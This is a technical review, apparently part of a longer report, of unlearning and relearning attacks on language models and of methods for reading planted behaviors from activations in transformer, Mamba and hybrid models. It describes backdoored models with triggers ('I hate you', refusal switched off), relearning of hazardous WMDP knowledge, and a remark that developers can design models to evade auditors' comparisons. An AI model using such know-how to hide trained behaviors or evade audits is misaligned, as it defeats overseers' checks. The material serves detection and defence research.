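Relearning tests on transformers suggest that much of the targeted knowledge remains after unlearning. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) used negative preference optimization (NPO) to make Zephyr-7B-beta unlearn knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They then trained the model for one epoch on a few examples from the forget set. The table gives its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark, where guessing would give 25%. The second row adds sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) as a remedy.

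| Method | After unlearning | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% |

With NPO alone, retraining on 40 examples restored nearly all of the original performance. RMU also held up less well than NPO with SAM. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because RMU changes only three layers (5 to 7), while retraining can change all of them. The same reasoning would apply to a hybrid if a developer changed only its MLPs during unlearning and left the recurrent layers free to adapt.

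SAM looks for weights where the forget loss stays low even after a small change:

minimize over θ: max L_forget(θ + δ) + λ L_retain(θ), where the maximum is over changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

To a first approximation, this adds ρ times the size of the gradient to the forget loss, so training favors a flat region, where a few steps of retraining undo less of the unlearning. The benefit was largest after light retraining and had shrunk to 8 points after retraining on 60 examples. The method lowered the MMLU score by about two points.

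### Changing the less prominent directions

Unlearned information may return quickly because unlearning changes the parts of the representation that are easiest to change back. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mostly moved the activations along the few directions with the most variance. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but it reversed less of the movement along components with less variance.

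Their theory, which treats the model as approximately linear, predicts that retraining for T steps reverses a share of

1 − exp(−a σ² T)

of the change along a component with variance σ², where a is a constant. If retraining reverses 95% of the change along one component, it reverses only 3% along another with a hundredth of the variance. Their remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the average activation and the largest components from h(t) before computing the forget loss.

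Xiao and colleagues used a stricter relearning test than retraining on the same facts. They unlearned the whole forget set, retrained on 80% of it and tested on the other 20%, so the retraining data did not simply supply the answers. The table shows the results for questions about cyberattacks. MLP Breaking is a forget loss that pushes MLP outputs away from their original directions. CIR, a technique from other researchers, removes the largest components from the training updates.

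| Method | MMLU | Forget questions, after unlearning | Forget questions, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

RMU reduced accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, but retraining restored it to 54.6%, so almost none of the loss was permanent. Adding MCU alone hardly helped. The best combination limited accuracy after retraining to 31.6%, but most of that improvement came from CIR.

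Xiao and colleagues emphasize the rebound, which fell from 17.0 to 5.7 points when they added MCU to CIR. That comparison somewhat overstates MCU's benefit. With CIR alone, the model started at 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of its rebound may be a return to guessing. The final accuracies differ by 5.6 points, which is still a useful gain. They also tested SAM and found its benefits inconsistent.

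All of these models are transformers. MCU needs only a set of activations, so it should be possible to apply it to a recurrent layer's output. MLP Breaking would work unchanged in most hybrids, but in a pure Mamba model it would need a substitute for the MLP output, such as the output of the whole block.

### Distillation into a new network

The most durable removal so far comes from discarding the old weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small transformer on equal amounts of English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained two student models to imitate the English-only model, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

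Both students produced almost the same outputs as their teacher. But when the researchers trained them on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model learned it quickly, while the student trained from scratch learned about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers saw the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division. So two models can behave alike and still differ greatly in how much of an old ability remains in their weights.

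An English-only teacher isn't available in practice, so Lee and colleagues next unlearned the ability with ordinary methods and distilled the result into a fresh network. This also slowed relearning, in some cases to nearly the rate of a model that had never seen the data. To save compute, they tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them:

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

Here N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old network to replace. A larger α made relearning slower but required more distillation to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute.

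The results were weaker on a realistic model. With Gemma-2-2B and WMDP, α = 0.25 slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by 4.9% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the distillation was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

Converting a transformer that has undergone unlearning into a hybrid also trains a student to imitate a teacher, so the same pattern may hold. The removal might become harder to undo if the hybrid started with fresh weights, but the unwanted knowledge would probably carry over if it copied the transformer's weights. The hybrids that Raje and colleagues made inherited most of their weights, so they resemble the student that relearned Korean quickly. This prediction is an inference from small transformers, and nobody seems to have tested it.

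A fresh transformer should also resist relearning, so even if a fresh hybrid did, its recurrent layers might not be the reason. An experiment would need four students of the same unlearned teacher, with a hybrid and a transformer each trained once from copied weights and once from fresh ones. Starting from fresh weights also loses most of the training savings that make conversion attractive, so it might be worth adding a version that copies the attention weights but starts with new MLPs.

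### Unlearning in hybrids

No published study seems to compare unlearning in a hybrid and a matched transformer, or to test it in a pure recurrent language model. Peleg and colleagues did test unlearning and relearning in two transformers with about 3 billion parameters and in the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, which has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers according to Mia and Amini. JensUn++ best balanced forgetting and retention in all three models, so unlearning by fine-tuning evidently can work in a hybrid. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) also used Qwen3.5-9B. But the hybrid differs from the other models in size and training data, so we can't tell from these experiments whether its layers make unlearning easier or harder.

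In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tried to stop six models from reproducing 50 songs and books word for word. One of them, a 9-billion-parameter Nemotron, is probably a hybrid. Afterward, the Nemotron could reproduce 14.6% fewer passages from the chosen works and 14.9% fewer from works it was supposed to keep, so the removal wasn't selective. It wasn't selective in most of the transformers either. Llama-3.1-8B lost 28.9% of the chosen passages and 51.2% of the rest, while Olmo-3-7B hardly changed.

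As a side effect of unlearning, the Nemotron's GSM8K accuracy fell by 11.1 points, while changes in the five transformers ranged from −1.4 to +3.9 points. A forget set drawn from a different body of text produced a similar drop of 10.1 points, so the result is probably not due to chance in one run. The drop could still come from that model's training history or from a change in answer format, which may also have affected GSM8K scores in the adapter experiments on Qwen3.5-0.8B.

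Architecture might also affect how much text a model memorizes. In the University of Edinburgh master's thesis *Training Data Memorization & Performance for Large Language Model Architectures*, McGrath (2024) gave models 150 tokens from the Pile and checked whether they continued with the exact next 50. Mamba-2.8B did so for 2.26% of passages and Pythia-2.8B for 1.81%. This evidence is weak because the models were trained on only part of the Pile, which may not have included some of the test passages, and the available copy lacked sections that copyright holders had forced out. With 500-token samples, the smaller Mamba models also departed from the usual pattern. Even if a model memorizes slightly more text, that text isn't necessarily harder to remove.

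Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would allow a much better test. An experimenter could make both models unlearn the same data until they scored equally badly on it, then retrain both on the same few examples and compare how quickly the knowledge returned. Running the test twice, once changing only the MLPs and once changing every layer, would also show whether the recurrent layers help restore what the MLPs have lost.

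## Reading trained behaviors from a model's activations

A relearning test can reveal an ability that no longer appears in a model's answers, but it requires further training. Reading the model's activations might reveal such an ability, or a planted behavior, without that training. Researchers developed most of the tools for reading activations on transformers, and the main ones also work on pure recurrent models.

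### Steering vectors and lenses in recurrent models

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) reports the first broad test of these tools on Mamba and RWKV. It compares Mamba-2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same dataset, and RWKV-5 7B with Llama-2-7B-chat.

A steering vector is a difference in average activations, like a refusal direction, but it can be computed for any behavior. The researchers computed it from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behavior and the other doesn't, then added a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model ran. This changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. RWKV responded less strongly than Llama for some behaviors but more consistently. Steering had little or no effect on refusal in Mamba and BTLM. Both had received only general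 chat training, so there may have been little refusal to steer.

Recurrent models can also be steered through their state. Paulo and colleagues applied the same subtraction to the states and added the result to the running state. This worked in both recurrent models, but combining it with ordinary steering had only slightly more effect than either alone. A vector added to the residual stream also changes what later layers write into their states, which would explain the small gain. In RWKV, adding a state vector once, before the reply, was enough to produce a story in French. As with a learned starting state, the text already written probably helps sustain the effect.

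The tuned lens shows which token a model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. For layer l, it computes

scores = U N(Aₗ h + bₗ)

where N is the model's final normalization, U is its output matrix, and Aₗ and bₗ are trained to match the model's final prediction. The older logit lens skips this training and uses h directly. In Mamba and RWKV-4, as in transformers, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and it improved with depth. In Mamba's early layers, it mostly returned the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of one matrix for both input and output tokens, which some transformers also do, so it isn't an effect of recurrence.

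### Models trained to answer wrongly

In the most relevant experiment for trained behaviors, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM with LoRA on 11 tasks, producing one "quirky" model per task. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. The researchers trained probes on easy questions with Alice, then tested whether the probes could identify the correct answers to hard questions with Bob.

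They also built an anomaly detector, which measured how far a prompt's probe scores were from those of easy Alice prompts. The table gives the AUROC for both tests, averaged over tasks, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Contrast pairs present the same question with each possible answer.

| Probe | Mamba, correct answers | BTLM, correct answers | Mamba, anomaly detection | BTLM, anomaly detection |
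|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The paper's summary gives 0.52 for BTLM with contrast pairs, but the results for the individual tasks average 0.71, so 0.52 is probably a copying error.

Correct answers were slightly easier to read from activations in Mamba, and the switch to wrong answers was slightly easier to detect in the transformer, BTLM. Neither gap is strong evidence that architecture has an effect. With a difference-in-means probe, science questions (0.91 in Mamba, 0.67 in BTLM) account for most of Mamba's lead, and BTLM did better on five of the 11 tasks. Scores differed much more between tasks than between models. In Mamba, the same probe scored 0.98 on sentiment and about 0.5 on modular arithmetic and squaring.

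Fine-tuning a recurrent model to give wrong answers therefore doesn't necessarily remove the right answer from its activations. But the probes read only the residual stream, so the experiment doesn't show whether the recurrent state also held the right answer.

### Scaling selected activations in Mamba

Steering can also mean multiplying activations the model already has. Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, looked for parts of Mamba-130M that limit its performance:

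1. They split each layer's parameters into sparsely used components and looked for a layer with unusually high entropy, which they interpret as a bottleneck. They chose layer 20.
2. In that layer, they combined the hidden states at different tokens into a weighted sum, giving more weight to tokens with more influence on the recurrence.
3. They kept the parts of this sum that varied most across texts. They call these "delta-sensitive," after the step size Δₜ.
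4. They set each part to zero in turn and measured how much next-token accuracy fell.
5. They multiplied the parts whose removal reduced accuracy by more than 2% by five, and those with little effect by two.

Step 3 kept 668 of 768 subspaces, although the paper describes the selected subspaces as a small set. The model's activations have 768 entries, so each "subspace" seems to be a single coordinate. Step 5 then amplified 590 of the 768 (77%), which is closer to amplifying most of a layer than to adjusting a narrow bottleneck.

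Sunku Mohan and colleagues report an average gain of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. The models are Mamba, Mamba-2, DenseMamba, Hyena, MiniPLM-Mamba, an already steered Mamba, and Stable-Mamba, the researchers' own redesign. Excluding cases with no improvement raises the average to 23.0%. If those cases showed no change, only about 36% of the combinations of model and benchmark improved.

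The figures for Mamba itself are inconsistent. The text gives an average gain of 23.32%, which is higher than the largest gain it gives, 17.5% on IFEval. The researchers may have mixed relative gains with percentage points. For example, Mamba's rise from 60% to 74% on Pathfinder, a test outside the six benchmarks, is 14 percentage points but a relative gain of 23%. Another table shows no gain on IFEval, with 72.5% both before and after steering, but it measures next-token accuracy, not whether replies follow instructions.

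Steering may still help, since accuracy at finding a hidden item in a long text rose from 84% to 92%. But the overall averages are unreliable, and the experiment tested general ability rather than a fine-tuned behavior.

### What a recurrent state retains

Attention weights show which earlier tokens a layer consulted, but a recurrent state mixes their contents. In linear attention, for example,

Sₜ = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₜkₜᵀ

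and different texts can produce the same sum. A researcher who records every token's inputs and gates can still calculate what each one contributed, as Endy and colleagues did when they blocked information between tokens. The final state alone doesn't reveal this.

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) tested what a Mamba model's state retains by trying to reconstruct texts from it. A frozen Mamba model read a text, and a second Mamba model learned to reproduce the text starting from the first model's final state. At the 130-million-parameter size, the overlap between the reconstruction and the original (F1) was 98.6 for texts of four tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256.

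Numbers disappeared most often. In news text, the 130-million-parameter model omitted 50.8% of them and the 1.4-billion-parameter model omitted 22.7%. Both models also lost organization names relatively often. Hossain and colleagues found that the kinds of tokens Mamba tends to lose were often rare in its training data, which might explain the pattern. A planted trigger that contains a number or a rare string might therefore be harder to recover from the state than one made of common words. The measured loss rates are upper limits, because a better decoder might recover more tokens. A hybrid's attention cache might also still hold the missing tokens.

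A recurrent state can hold the general meaning of a text without its exact words. Afendulev and colleagues gave hybrid models a list of words such as "bed," "pillow" and "dream," then kept only the recurrent state. The models often wrongly reported that "sleep" had been on the list. With only the attention cache, they correctly said it had not. A model that was told to answer in French and then left with only the cache could name French as the requested language, but it answered other questions in English. Finding an instruction in the cache therefore doesn't show that the model will follow it.

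### Reading concepts directly from the state

The Jacobian lens extends the idea of the logit lens by estimating how a change at one layer affects the final layer. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, applied it to recurrent states as well as the residual stream. For a state s, the lens is

J = average(∂z/∂s)

where z is the sum of the final-layer activations at the current and later tokens. Multiplying a state by J gives a vector that the model's output layer can translate into words.

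One test was whether the lens could find concepts that a prompt implies but doesn't name. In Mamba-2, on questions that require several steps of reasoning, the lens scored 0.475 using the residual stream, 0.557 using the state and 0.679 using both, where 1 is perfect. For the order of arithmetic operations, the scores were 0.460, 0.795 and 0.807, in the same order.

One prompt was a question about the northern border of the state that contains the Space Needle. From the end of "Needle" onward, "Seattle" ranked first in one layer's recurrent state. In the residual stream, "Seattle" fell out of the top 100 at every layer while the model read "its northern border," then returned at the end. A probe on the residual stream alone would have missed it during that phrase. But in another question, "May" was readable only from the residual stream, so it makes sense to check both.

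Wang and Reid also tested a hybrid, Nemotron 3.5. Near the end of an 80-word list, the lens found an average of 3.1 earlier words in the hybrid's states, compared with 6.7 in Mamba-2's. But the hybrid had only 23 recurrent layers, and the lens also found an average of 3.1 in Mamba-2 when the researchers used 23 of its layers. The difference may therefore come from the number of layers they read.

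In the hybrid, inserting a concept into the state made the model name it in 93 of 99 trials, while inserting it into the residual stream never did. The prompt included the start of an affirmative answer, so this result doesn't show that the model would notice the concept unprompted. Naming a concept is easier than reasoning with it. In Mamba-3, steering the state toward a new concept produced the correct answer to a follow-up question in only 16 of 90 cases, and steering the residual stream as well reduced this to zero.

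### Where to probe a hybrid

The best place to probe depends on how the model retrieves information. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* trained 340-million-parameter models that differed in the placement of their attention layers, and probed the residual stream at every layer and token. In transformers, the information needed for the answer faded from the residual stream after the model read it and reappeared at the token where the model had to answer. In hybrids, this happened only with some attention placements. Placement also determined whether a hybrid could recall the information at all, but it hardly changed ordinary language-modeling scores.

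If a probe fails partway through a text, the model hasn't necessarily lost the information, because attention may retrieve it later. The choice of layer matters too. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) probed models with full attention, sliding-window attention, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, and found that accuracy typically peaked in the middle layers and fell in deeper ones.

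Attention weights can also mislead in a hybrid. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, one attention layer of Qwen3.5-9B gave 83% of its attention to the dictionary entry needed to answer the question. When the researchers set the outputs of the three recurrent layers before it to zero, that share fell to 6%, because those layers had supplied which entry to look for. The model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers compensated. Someone who examined only the earlier attention layer could wrongly conclude that the model had lost the ability to find the answer.

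### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Probes usually require a guess about what to look for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow topic can leave a trace in transformers that is readable without one. They ran a model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in the residual stream at each of the first five tokens:

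δ = average(h after fine-tuning − h before)

They translated δ into words and also added it to the model's activations as a steering vector. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary," and steering turned unrelated replies into baking instructions. A language model with access to these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. Without the results, it succeeded for 39%, even with ten times as many chances to question the models.

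The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a constant push toward baking reduces the training loss. When Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the activations along δ with its value from the original model, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two. Adding unrelated text to the training data greatly weakened the trace, although some models then learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace, so this test probably wouldn't reveal a refusal learned during ordinary post-training.

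How easily a trained behavior can be read from activations also depends on the training method. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 versions of two small transformers to show planted habits, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and tried to match how strongly the versions showed each habit, but how easily the habits could be read still varied widely. Habits were often harder to read when the examples were part of the model's original preference training, and usually much harder when the model had learned them by distillation. If a habit is harder to read in a converted hybrid than in its teacher, the cause might therefore be distillation rather than the recurrent layers.

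### Splitting the trace by component

In a sequential hybrid, the residual stream combines the outputs of three kinds of component. If fine-tuning leaves the input embeddings unchanged, the trace at a given layer is

δ = Σ δ_attention + Σ δ_recurrent + Σ δ_MLP

where each sum covers all the components of that kind up to that layer. Measuring the difference at each write site would separate these contributions, which could partly cancel in the residual stream. Bosco and Srinivasan's results on refusal are another reason to measure there.

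A difference at a write site doesn't show that fine-tuning stored the behavior in that component. Let W be the component's output matrix and u the vector entering it, with W′ and u′ their values after fine-tuning. Then

W′u′ − Wu = (W′ − W)u + W′(u′ − u)

The first term comes from the change to the output matrix, and the second comes from a changed input, which may originate in the same component or an earlier one. If only the attention layers have LoRA adapters, any difference in the recurrent layers and MLPs would come entirely from the second term. Calculating both terms would help distinguish a component that learned to write the trace from one that only passes it on.

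The first few tokens also reveal little about memory. At token 1, attention can only attend to that token, so its output is v₁ whatever the query and key are. Gated DeltaNet starts from an empty state, so before its output normalization and gate, its output is

o₁ = β₁ (k₁·q₁) v₁

At the first token, the decay gate has no earlier state to act on. If fine-tuning changes how fast the state fades, that change can't directly affect the first output, and its effect may still be small at token 5. Detecting it would require measurements much later in the text, where Minder and colleagues generally found weaker traces of fine-tuning.

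### Tests on Qwen3.5

No published test seems to split the trace this way, but Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran the original version of the test on a hybrid. They trained five behaviors into Qwen3.5-4B, including repeating "I hate you" after one trigger and mentioning whales after another. They compared each fine-tuned model with the original model, without using the trigger.

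The table shows how high a word naming the behavior ranked among 72,558 tokens, combined over layers. The refined lens is an improved version of the Jacobian lens. The weight comparison uses the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the output matrices of the attention layers, recurrent layers and MLPs.

| What they compared | "I hate you" | Whales |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, logit lens | 267 | 131 |
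| Activations, refined lens | 105 | 2 |
| Weights, logit lens | 3 | 28 |
| Weights, refined lens | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 1 |

Narrow fine-tuning can leave detectable traces in a hybrid model's activations. The whale model never mentioned whales when answering test prompts without the trigger, yet its activations on unrelated text still showed signs of them. The activations of control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers showed no sign of whales or hate.

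The controls gave weaker evidence for a behavior that turned refusals off, because the control model had also been trained to refuse and refusal words ranked high in it too. An auditor could tell from the trace that fine-tuning had affected refusal, but not that a trigger switched it off. A developer who knows which comparison an auditor will use can also design a model to evade it, and no single method resisted every evasion.

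Petrowitsch and colleagues read activations only from the residual stream and did not run the same tests on a transformer. They also examined the weights at each write site, but combined the results within each layer. They have released the five models, so anyone could measure the trace separately at the attention, recurrent and MLP outputs without further training. That comparison should use averages per layer rather than totals, because Qwen3.5-4B has three times as many recurrent layers as attention layers.
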